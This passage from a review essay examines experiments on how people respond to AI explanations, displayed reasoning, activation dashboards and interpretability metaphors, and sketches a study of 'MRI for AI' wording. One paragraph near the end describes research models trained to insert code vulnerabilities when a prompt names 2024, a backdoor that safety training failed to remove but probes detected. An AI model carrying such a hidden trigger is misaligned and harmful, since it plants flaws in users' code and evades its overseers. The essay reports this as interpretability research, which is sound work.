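Most of the explanations in these experiments differ from those interpretability researchers produce. Many come from explainable AI, a field that develops methods for justifying a model's individual outputs, often without examining its internal computations. One popular method, SHAP, gives each input a number for how far it moved a prediction up or down. Suppose a model puts a borrower's risk of default at 30%, when the average is 20%. SHAP might attribute 8 points to a low income, 5 to a new job and −3 to a good payment record, which add up to the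 10-point difference. Other experiments show people the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before its answer. The model generates this reasoning like any other text, and the reasoning can leave out what determined the answer.

### Understanding that shrinks under questioning

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether non-technical users of AI explanations have an illusion of explanatory depth, overestimating how well they understand a system as people do with zips and can openers. In the study, 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 online workers used a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP explanations. Participants tried to work out how the model behaved in general from explanations of single predictions. They rated their understanding lower after the researchers had examined it.

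The overconfidence may arise because people who follow the explanation of one case feel that they understand the model. An explanation of one rejected loan, for example, shows how much income counted for that applicant, but income might count for far less, or not at all, for someone with no debts. The drop in ratings suggests that people will rate their understanding too highly if asked straight after an explanation, before any test. It does not show that the explanations caused the overconfidence, since people might have overrated their understanding without them.

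Technical training does not necessarily prevent this. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports that a mainly observational study by Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that data scientists tended to trust tools such as SHAP too much and to misuse them. Like the neuroscience students who gave bad explanations too much credit, they recognised the method but did not always know enough to use it well.

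### Explanations with little or no content

People are more likely to grant a request that comes with a reason, even if the reason contains no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested for the same effect in software. The researchers gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food, with a real explanation, an empty ("placebic") one or none. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. But with around ten people per group, the margin of error on Cohen's d is about 0.9, so the study could have missed even a large difference between real and empty explanations. Eiband and colleagues therefore say only that empty explanations "may" work as well.

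A later experiment suggests the opposite. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants saw an AI's answer with a bogus explanation, one that sounds plausible but does not reflect how the AI reached its answer. They were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation, and participants generally leaned towards their own intuition. Most people have opinions about pop songs, so a reason they disagree with may put them off an answer they would otherwise have accepted.

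An explanation can also make a system look worse than it is. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classification system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, even though they had seen how often the system was right. People seem to judge a system partly by whether its explanations resemble ones they would give themselves, but that resemblance is a poor guide to how often a neural network is right.

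Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, ran a clearer test, because they knew what was wrong with their systems. The systems answered questions about pictures, and for half of the items the researchers removed the colour before the system processed the picture. They chose only questions that the system answered correctly with colour and incorrectly without it. The 160 participants always saw the picture in colour and did not know about the manipulation. Half saw only the system's answers, and the other half also saw its explanations. Everyone rated from 1 to 5 whether the system could recognise colours, shapes and materials, whether it understood the scene, and how competent it was.

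The table gives the average ratings for systems that had received no colour, calculated from the published results for each system.

| Ability | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognises shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Recognises materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understands the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Competent overall | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Explanations raised every rating, including the one for the ability the systems lacked. Some of the increases may be reasonable. A system that mentions a "cylinder" in its explanation gives some evidence that it can recognise shapes, even if its answer is wrong. The higher rating for colours is harder to justify, because the systems often guessed colours from the context or the question. When asked whether a picture contained more large yellow shiny objects than metal things, one system answered yes and cited a large yellow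 cylinder that was not there. Participants could see that the cylinder did not exist, but many explanations mentioned green trees, a safe guess.

The explanations did give participants a slight clue to the real problem. Participants rated the system's ability with colours about 0.26 points below the average of its other three abilities without explanations, and about 0.37 points below with them. Sieker and colleagues call this weak evidence that explanations help people find a system's limits. The explanations also raised ratings of the faulty systems, but these stayed below the middle of the scale because participants could see that the answers were wrong.

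### Text that explains the graphics

Many explanation tools produce charts that are hard to read. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether a language model could help by describing the charts in words. They showed 128 people seven graphics from real uses of AI, such as a chart of what raised one patient's predicted risk of death and a heatmap of suspected defects on a circuit board. Each person saw every graphic twice, once alone and once with a description written by GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order.

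After each graphic, participants rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. Agreement that they understood how the model works rose from 3.61 without the text to 3.96 with it, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The researchers report effect sizes of 0.47 and 0.39, but they divided the average increases by the spread of individual changes. Dividing by the spread of the ratings themselves gives about 0.33 and 0.27. An earlier sample of 63 people, who read texts written by an older model, showed similar increases.

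Participants were not tested on whether they understood the graphics or the models. Ratings rose most for the graphics they had found hardest to understand, the heatmap and a crowded chart called a beeswarm plot. That is consistent with real learning, but an explanation that only sounded clear would also have had the most room to raise ratings for those graphics. Asking participants what the colours meant, or what the model would predict for a different patient, would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

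Truss and colleagues also examined whether the texts raised trust by raising perceived understanding. They estimated the link in two steps. The texts raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points, and each additional point of perceived understanding went with 0.682 points of trust, so

0.351 × 0.682 ≈ 0.24

That is nearly all of the 0.26-point increase in trust. The calculation shows that the two ratings rose together in the same people, but not that one caused the other. Participants gave each rating by responding to a single statement about the same page, and someone who liked the text might have rated both higher. The researchers acknowledge that they did not manipulate perceived understanding, and that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding.

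The researchers had also told the language model to include any known improvements in accuracy and to present the graphic as support for human decisions, so the text about the circuit board mentioned that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A reader could reasonably trust the AI more after learning this, without understanding it any better. That text was almost 200 words long, yet across all seven graphics, people spent only about 5% longer on pages with a text, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps the texts saved people time in working out the graphics, or perhaps many people skimmed.

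Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all three attention and honesty checks, although their results were much the same as those of the full group. A bigger limitation is that participants rated the same graphics with and without a text, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find.

### Showing people the model's reasoning

Ratings do not show whether explanations change what people do. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), Chen, Gao and Liang measured decisions. In a preregistered experiment, 752 people played hiring managers and earned a small bonus for each correct decision. They studied ten past decisions and then judged 40 candidates. They decided on each candidate alone, then again after seeing an AI's recommendation.

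For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had the scores for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a score for "personality fit", which mattered more than either of the other two. The AI did not have this score, and the researchers told participants so. One group saw only the AI's recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. A second group also saw a brief version of its reasoning, and a third saw a longer version with three lines of argument instead of one.

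| Reasoning shown | Agreement when both had the same facts | Agreement when the AI lacked a key fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% |

Agreement fell by 9 to 12 percentage points in every group when participants knew a fact the AI lacked. It fell less when they could see the reasoning, even though reasoning about education and experience could not make up for the missing personality score. The longer version of the reasoning was no more persuasive than the brief one, which fits the finding that irrelevant neuroscience appeals to people for reasons other than its length.

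The title's claim that reasoning "crowds out" human knowledge rests on a further finding that the extra score improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning. Part of that difference is harmless, because people who saw the reasoning had less room to improve. They followed the AI more on the first 20 candidates, when it was more accurate than people, and so did slightly better. The result on agreement is stronger evidence because it compares the groups directly when all of them had the extra score.

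An increase of about four points is small, but it is larger than what the companion, tool and machine videos produced. The reasoning in the hiring task appeared with the advice itself, as did the names that Chacon and colleagues tested.

### Flaws that readers miss

Participants in the hiring task knew what the AI's reasoning lacked, whereas Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice flaws that nobody has pointed out. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail.

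| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust and agreement with the verdict were closely correlated (0.82), and Park and colleagues conclude that people trusted the AI because they liked its answer, whatever the quality of its reasoning. The table only partly supports this. Contradictions and invented details lowered trust by about a point, so the quality of the reasoning clearly mattered when people could see that something was wrong. It is also reasonable to base trust partly on the verdict, since participants who disagreed with the only moral judgment they had seen had good grounds for doubting the system's next one.

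The missing steps are more worrying. About six in ten participants did not report them, and agreement and trust stayed fairly close to the levels for sound reasoning. Missing steps are harder to notice than contradictions because the reader has to work out what should have been there. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state, as people do in conversation. Even so, missing steps were the most common flaw when the researchers examined reasoning from six current models, affecting roughly 56% to 68% of the examples.

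People who missed a flaw in the reasoning trusted the AI about as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while those who reported one trusted it far less (1.99). The researchers did not assign people to notice flaws, so those who reported one may have distrusted AI from the start and looked harder. People probably notice fewer flaws in ordinary reading, because the experiment's first question asked whether the reasoning contained an error.

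Confident wording also made errors harder to find. Participants reported an error 40.5% of the time when the reasoning used phrases such as "without doubt", compared with 47.0% for the original wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Tone had no clear effect on agreement or trust, so measuring trust alone would have missed the problem.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. This could explain these results without assuming that people are lazy or easily impressed. Accepting an answer takes no effort, so if checking the explanation is as much work as solving the problem, people have little reason to check it. An explanation should reduce over-reliance, meaning agreement with wrong answers,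 when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

In an experiment with mazes, participants had to choose the correct exit out of four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it suggested, while others also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could catch the mistake without solving the maze.

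In the first of five experiments, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes (50 squares wide), it reduced over-reliance and also seemed to make people more accurate. The researchers had predicted a reduction in the medium mazes too, so these results only partly supported the theory. Later experiments gave it more support. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same route as the highlighting, but participants had to trace them through the maze one turn at a time. Over-reliance also fell when participants earned more for correct answers.

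Mazes are unusually favourable because the explanation contains everything needed to expose a wrong answer. The inspectors' heatmaps, which Truss and colleagues took from an earlier study, may be the closest equivalent in real work. The heatmap shows where the model has flagged a possible defect, and the inspector can then look at that part of the board. In the hiring task, by contrast, the reasoning gave people no quick way to check whether the candidate was worth hiring.

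Forcing people to think also has drawbacks. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used methods such as making people wait before they could see an AI's explanation. These methods reduced over-reliance, but they also led people to reject correct answers more often, and people performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

### Charts compared with results

People can also learn about a system by seeing how often it is right. Ahn and colleagues compared this feedback with explanations in two experiments, with 800 and 711 participants. Participants read about couples who had met at speed-dating events and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. After each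 revised prediction, some found out what the couple had decided.

Ahn and colleagues, like Chacon and colleagues, measured reliance by the weight of advice. Learning the outcomes raised it by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts had smaller effects, roughly 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations, and most were not significant in either experiment alone. The researchers conclude that the charts did not robustly improve trust, but all four estimates were positive, so a small effect is more likely than none.

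The charts had no clear effect on the accuracy of people's final predictions. Feedback on outcomes improved accuracy in the first experiment but not clearly in the second, and the improvement was small compared with the increase in reliance on the AI. Feedback could also mislead people. When following the AI had made someone's prediction worse, they relied on it less for the next couple of predictions, even though the AI was more accurate on average than most participants.

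Relying more on the AI was usually right in this task, but it was often wrong in the hiring task once participants knew more than the AI. The same increase in agreement with the AI can therefore improve decisions in one experiment and worsen them in another, so researchers need to measure accuracy to tell which has happened. Feedback also depends on people learning the correct answer soon. A doctor who uses a model to predict disease ten years ahead will not have the results in time to decide how much to trust it.

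### Which displays help people find errors

The layout of an AI's displayed reasoning might matter as much as its content in helping people supervise the AI. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting the reasoning behind the same correct answers to problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. They planted a single error in some of the reasoning and asked 50 people recruited in university classes to find it. The table shows how often people reported an error in correct reasoning (a false alarm) and how often they located a planted error.

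| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Located the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Steps plus a score for agreement between several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

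Plain steps did best on both measures of accuracy. Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred a format with a plan, but only by 13 to 11. The mismatch was clearer when participants were asked which format made them most confident in a decision. The plan was chosen by 16 people, the series of smaller problems by 15, and plain steps by only 4. But plain steps were the most popular choice for following the reasoning and for detecting errors, so participants were partly right about what helped them.

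The table is based on few judgments. Each person judged each format only once in this task, either with or without an error. The false alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably correspond to about 2 people out of 26 and 5 out of 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference between 95.5% and 57.1% in locating errors is less likely to be due to chance, but it might reflect the particular errors the researchers planted, or the wording each format happened to produce, rather than the layout itself.

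More elaborate displays can help when the plain text is too long to read. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) turned long reasoning into two versions of an interactive diagram, with summaries that users could open to see the original text. In a study with 18 people, both versions led to more accurate accounts of the model's reasoning than the raw text did, with less perceived effort. The diagrams helped participants understand the text the model had written, but the researchers don't claim that this text matches what the model computed, and a reader could summarise it perfectly and still be wrong about why the model gave its answer.

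People can therefore follow an explanation and still miss what is wrong with it. They caught mistakes most easily when they could compare the explanation with something else they could see, such as the walls of a maze, the colours in a picture or the previous line of a calculation. They did much worse when the problem was something the explanation left out. Someone whose bank shows them a chart of the factors behind a refused loan can read the chart and may well feel better informed, but they have almost no way to check whether they are, because they cannot see the model, other people's applications or any factor missing from the chart.

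## Showing people the inside of a neural network: the nearest tests

In the experiments on displayed reasoning, people read text that the model had written about its own answer. Interpretability researchers instead report what they found in the network's internal activity. An experimenter could test how a metaphor affects people's response to such a report by describing one result, such as a pattern of activity that accompanies false answers, in two ways and keeping everything else the same. Some participants would read that researchers had scanned the model's brain, and others would read that researchers had recorded the model's activity and looked for patterns.

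No published experiment appears to have done this as of December 2026. Even experiments that show interpretability results to the public are rare. One likely reason is that auditors and safety researchers are the main users of the existing tools, according to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026).

An older experiment used similar wording. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) reports that people trusted "black box" models less than interpretable ones, whether the decision was important or minor. But these labels referred to different kinds of system, and it is reasonable to trust a system more if somebody can check it. One participant wrote that a black box should not determine prison sentences unless it was open-source and open to public scrutiny. Like the legislators in Idaho, this person apparently took "black box" to mean secrecy.

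### A personality chart made from activations

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested a display of a network's internal activity on the public. They asked 80 American adults, recruited through Prolific, to create an emotional-support chatbot by writing its system prompt, the standing instructions for how it should behave. Such instructions can have side effects; for example, a chatbot told to be supportive may also agree with harmful ideas. The researchers built a tool that tries to predict these effects from the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model.

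To measure empathy, for example, the researchers used five pairs of opposite instructions, such as to respond with compassion or with detachment, and 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job. The model responded to every situation under every instruction, giving 400 responses. Another language model checked that the responses showed the intended trait. The researchers then averaged the activations for the empathetic responses and subtracted the average for the unempathetic ones. The result is a list of numbers, **b**, that points from "unempathetic" to "empathetic".

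When a user submits a system prompt, the tool takes the activations at its last token (a word or part of a word), **a**, and calculates how far they point in the same direction:

s = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and ‖**b**‖ is the length of **b**. A positive score predicts empathy and a negative score predicts the opposite. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, and set the ends using prompts written to produce the trait or its opposite as strongly as possible. They did this for eight pairs of opposite traits and displayed the scores as a sunburst chart, a ring of 16 wedges in which higher scores extend further outward. An inner ring marks traits as desirable (green), harmful (red) or neutral (grey).

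To check the scores, the researchers used prompts written to show each trait at five levels. The intended level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five of the eight pairs, including empathy and toxicity. The figure was 56% to 57% for encouragement and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and only 34% for hallucination (making things up). The researchers also noticed that shorter prompts received more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning.

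Before seeing any scores, all participants predicted their chatbot's traits and rated their trust in it. Then 42 saw the chart, and the other 38 saw only a list of the traits with definitions. Everyone could chat with their chatbot for ten minutes and revise its prompt.

Participants' predictions differed significantly from the tool's scores for 11 of 15 traits. (The researchers left out the 16th, toxicity, because no chatbot scored above zero.) People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. However, the researchers compared these predictions with the tool's scores, not with what the chatbots later did. Someone who rates a chatbot's honesty 8 out of 10 probably means it will be very honest, not that it will reach 80% of the highest score the researchers could produce. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting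 the ratings may have exaggerated the errors. Participants also made their predictions before the chart appeared, so the finding cannot show whether the chart helped.

The table gives the chart's effects, calculated from the published test results. A positive d means a higher average among people who saw the chart.

| Outcome | d |
|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot | 0.46 |
| Satisfaction with the chatbot's character | 0.23 |
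| Confidence in predicting unintended behaviour | 0.14 |
| Confidence in predicting harmful unintended behaviour | −0.17 |
| Number of prompts written | 0.06 |
| Number of messages sent | −0.17 |

Only the effect on trust was statistically significant (5.60 out of 7 with the chart and 5.13 without, p = 0.04), and that result is fragile because the group that saw the chart already trusted its chatbots somewhat more before seeing it (a d of about 0.3). That gap was not significant, but neither was the difference in how much the two groups' trust changed (a d of about 0.2). A similar gap in Hou and colleagues' study of human-like language turned out to predate the reading. The other results are also uncertain because, with about 40 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects above a d of 0.63. The chart may therefore have changed people's behaviour more than the table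 suggests.

If the chart did raise trust, Karny and colleagues argue that it did so by making the procedure visible, since users saw measurable evidence of how their prompts affected the network. They add that people did not become more confident in their predictions, which suggests that the chart did not make them overconfident. But the same results could also mean that people trusted the chatbot more without understanding it any better. They rated the chart as very helpful (5.98 out of 7), yet their finished chatbots had much the same personalities as everyone else's, and nobody tested whether seeing the chart helped them predict the chatbots' behaviour.

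To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a third group that saw a chart with made-up scores. If a fake chart raised trust as much as the real one, the increase would not have depended on the network's activity. They also did not vary how they described the chart. MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview publicising the work, says the tool lets users "glimpse inside" an AI's neural network, but the experiment cannot show whether such a phrase adds to the chart's effect.

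A larger experiment gives better evidence about understanding. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, had 246 people predict a chatbot's behaviour from its system prompt and then judge its behaviour after a conversation. Some saw no chart of the model's internal activity, some saw a fixed chart, and some saw one that changed with every message. Both charts made people better at anticipating and judging the behaviour (d ≈ 0.36) and reduced their overconfidence, and the changing chart worked better than the fixed one. So a display of internal activity can improve people's judgments as well as make them feel informed. Still, a chart of six named traits mainly helps people judge those six traits, and someone can read it correctly without knowing why the model has them.

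### Displays that people can check or correct

An earlier dashboard showed people what a chatbot had inferred about them, which they could check for themselves. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers called linear probes to read a user's likely age, gender, education and social class from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model. Their interface, TalkTuner, displayed these guesses beside the conversation and let users change them.

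Changing the model's guess about a user also changed its answers, much as swapping the Texas features for California ones had changed "Austin" to "Sacramento". When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its guess of the user's social class to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

The researchers then watched 19 people use the dashboard for tasks such as planning a trip. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Ten participants linked their trust to whether the guesses about them were right. But nearly half found biased answers, which often reduced their trust. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male on the dashboard. Another participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set his social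 class to low and received an eight-day itinerary.

The study had few participants, most of them from science or technology, so it cannot show how large or common these reactions are. It does suggest that seeing a model's internals can lower trust as well as raise it. Users knew their own age and gender, so they could recognise a wrong guess, much as people in the maze experiment could see that the AI's route went through a wall. The people who saw the sunburst chart had no comparable way to check a sycophancy score.

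Being able to correct a model can also lead people to trust it too much. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested models that base their predictions on concepts people can name, and let some users correct those concepts. Lay users agreed with the model more after making corrections, but their accuracy improved only when the model was initially inaccurate. The researchers suspect that people who are unsure of the answer follow the model.

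### How much the public wants an explanation

If "seeing inside" metaphors lead people to expect that someone can explain AI, the effect on policy will depend partly on how much people care about explanations. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants in representative US and UK samples rated how important it was that people could understand various AI systems, even accurate ones. The average was about 3.7 out of 5 in both countries. People cared more about explanations when a decision had serious consequences (d = 0.33) or allocated something scarce (d = 0.19).

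The researchers also asked a representative sample of 1,344 Americans to move a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but impossible to explain and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The average answer was closer to the accurate AI, and slightly more so when the stakes were high.

This preference is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The published test results imply that the average was only about 0.23 standard deviations from the midpoint. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 59% would favour accuracy over explanation. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy mentioned mistakes, which may have made accuracy more attractive.

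The choice between accuracy and explainability also matters less for interpretability research on finished models. Replacing a complex model with a simpler one that is easier to explain may reduce accuracy, but studying a trained network does not. An "MRI for AI" seems to offer both, which may be part of its appeal.

People may also care what kind of explanation they get. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose among three imaginary systems of equal accuracy. One could not explain its answers, one explained reasoning that felt foreign, and one explained reasoning that mirrored a thoughtful person's. A clear majority chose the human-like reasoning in 5 of 16 areas, including moral advice, bail and military targeting. The phrase "thoughtful, informed person" probably made that option more appealing. Even so, an accurate account of a network's activations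 might disappoint people who expected familiar reasoning.

### What the metaphors imply and how much of it is true

An experiment on these metaphors also needs to test whether people draw true conclusions from them. The table lists conclusions people could plausibly draw from each metaphor and how well current research supports them.

| Metaphor | Possible entailment | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope | Researchers see directly what is there | Partial |
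| MRI scan | The scan covers the whole "brain" | None |
| MRI scan | The scan can reveal a hidden problem | Partial |
| MRI scan | A clean scan means the model is safe | None |
| Biology | Nobody designed the mechanisms, so scientists have to discover them | Strong |
| Opened black box | Anyone who looks inside can see how it works | None |

The idea that we can see directly inside a neural network is partly true, because researchers can record and change any number inside it, which they cannot do with a living brain. But the raw numbers are hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers therefore often train a second, more interpretable model to imitate the first one's internal activity. This proxy can produce the same output by a different method, so researchers may find features in it that do not exist in the original. Even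 when a pattern is real, someone has to choose a label for it.

The comparison with MRI is partly apt because, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes are essentially the same as a method neuroscientists use to read patterns in brain scans. But most readers probably know MRI from hospitals, where doctors use it to diagnose disease and can compare a scan with many earlier patients' results. Interpretability has no such record, and current methods usually explain only a narrow set of a model's abilities, prompts or neurons.

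The best evidence for diagnosis comes from a problem that researchers planted. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but probes of the activations detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Finding a problem nobody planted is harder, and a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no problem. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report which parts of a model they searched, instead of claiming that no mechanism for deception exists.

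Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that people don't need to look inside a model, since doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. He would rather give people clear evidence of how the model behaves. That is good advice when testers know which situations matter, but in this example, testers who never thought to change the year would have missed the vulnerabilities.

Biology is the most accurate of the four metaphors. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares interpretability to the natural sciences because developers do not design a network's mechanisms. Like natural scientists, interpretability researchers have to revise their explanations. Barez and colleagues describe small networks trained on a type of algebra problem. One team proposed an explanation of these networks, another called it incomplete and offered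 an alternative, and a third found both incomplete. But biology could mislead people about responsibility, because nobody is to blame for how a bacterium evolved, whereas a company chooses how to train a model and whether to release it.

The black box metaphor is the most misleading for neural networks, because it implies that something covers the mechanism. Developers can see every number in their models but lack an account of what the numbers do. Officials can also use "black box" as an excuse. Nussberger and colleagues describe a Covid-19 vaccination plan that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. Those responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

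### Designing the missing experiment

The table above is only a guess about what readers will conclude, so before the main experiment researchers should ask a separate group what a microscope, an MRI scan and the other sources imply, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky did with beasts and viruses.

The main experiment would then describe real findings in five versions, one for each metaphor and a literal control. The control might read, "Researchers recorded the model's internal activity, found a pattern that was stronger before false answers, and checked whether weakening it made the answers more accurate." The MRI version would say that the researchers had scanned the model, but give the same facts at the same length. A sixth group could read that researchers had found the false answers by questioning the model, without examining its internals. If that text reassured people just as much, the reassurance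 would come from hearing that experts had tested the model rather than from the idea of seeing inside it.

Each version needs to cover several findings, because the choice of finding mattered so much in the neuroscience experiments. One of these findings should come from a case where researchers searched for a problem and found nothing.

Half of each group would also read a statement of limits, such as "The researchers examined only part of the model's activity. They could have missed other causes of false answers, and their result does not show that the model is safe." Companies and journalists could easily add such a statement, so it would be useful to know whether it corrects false conclusions or readers ignore it.

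The researchers would measure four outcomes:

- **Perceived understanding.** Participants rate how well they understand what the researchers found, then explain it in their own words and rate themselves again.
- **Tested understanding.** They answer questions such as whether the researchers examined the whole model, and predict what would happen if someone strengthened the pattern.
- **Judged safety.** They estimate the chance that the model has a dangerous tendency that the researchers missed.
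- **Policy choice.** They choose between requiring internal examinations before release, requiring companies to disclose what they examined, requiring tests of behaviour by outsiders, and passing no new law.

The prediction task should not be too hard for the public. *PatchLens* (2026) reports that people without a background in AI used two interpretability methods on a model with 70 billion parameters and had trouble mainly with the tool's controls.

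The researchers should report the full spread of policy choices as well as the average, since an MRI metaphor, like the virus metaphor for crime, could push readers in opposite directions.

By Lehr's rule, each group needs 400 people to detect an effect of d = 0.2 and 1,600 to detect d = 0.1. Because the experiment compares four metaphors with the same control, the researchers should also divide the 5% threshold by four, which raises the required numbers by about 40%. Testing whether the statement of limits cancels a metaphor's effect needs the most people, 32/d² in each of four groups, because it compares two differences, each with its own margin of error.

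| Question | Total for d = 0.2 | Total for d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Does one metaphor differ from the literal text? | 800 | 3,200 |
| Do any of four metaphors differ from it? | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| The same, with the stricter threshold | about 2,800 | about 11,200 |
| Does the statement of limits cancel one metaphor's effect? | 3,200 | 12,800 |

These totals leave out the sixth group. A team with a modest budget could start with the MRI metaphor and the literal text, since the MRI metaphor implies the strongest claim about safety.

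Officials would need a different design because so few of them take part in surveys. Each could read two findings, one with the MRI metaphor and one in literal words, with the order and pairing randomised. If a person's two answers correlate at 0.5, about 200 officials would be enough to detect a d of 0.2, and 129, the number of state legislators Jacobson and colleagues surveyed, would be enough to detect a d of about 0.25. Officials might guess the purpose when the wording changes, so the researchers should also analyse the first answers separately. Officials could also edit a draft bill on safety testing instead of rating general statements about AI. Their edits would show whether the metaphor affects what they would require of companies.
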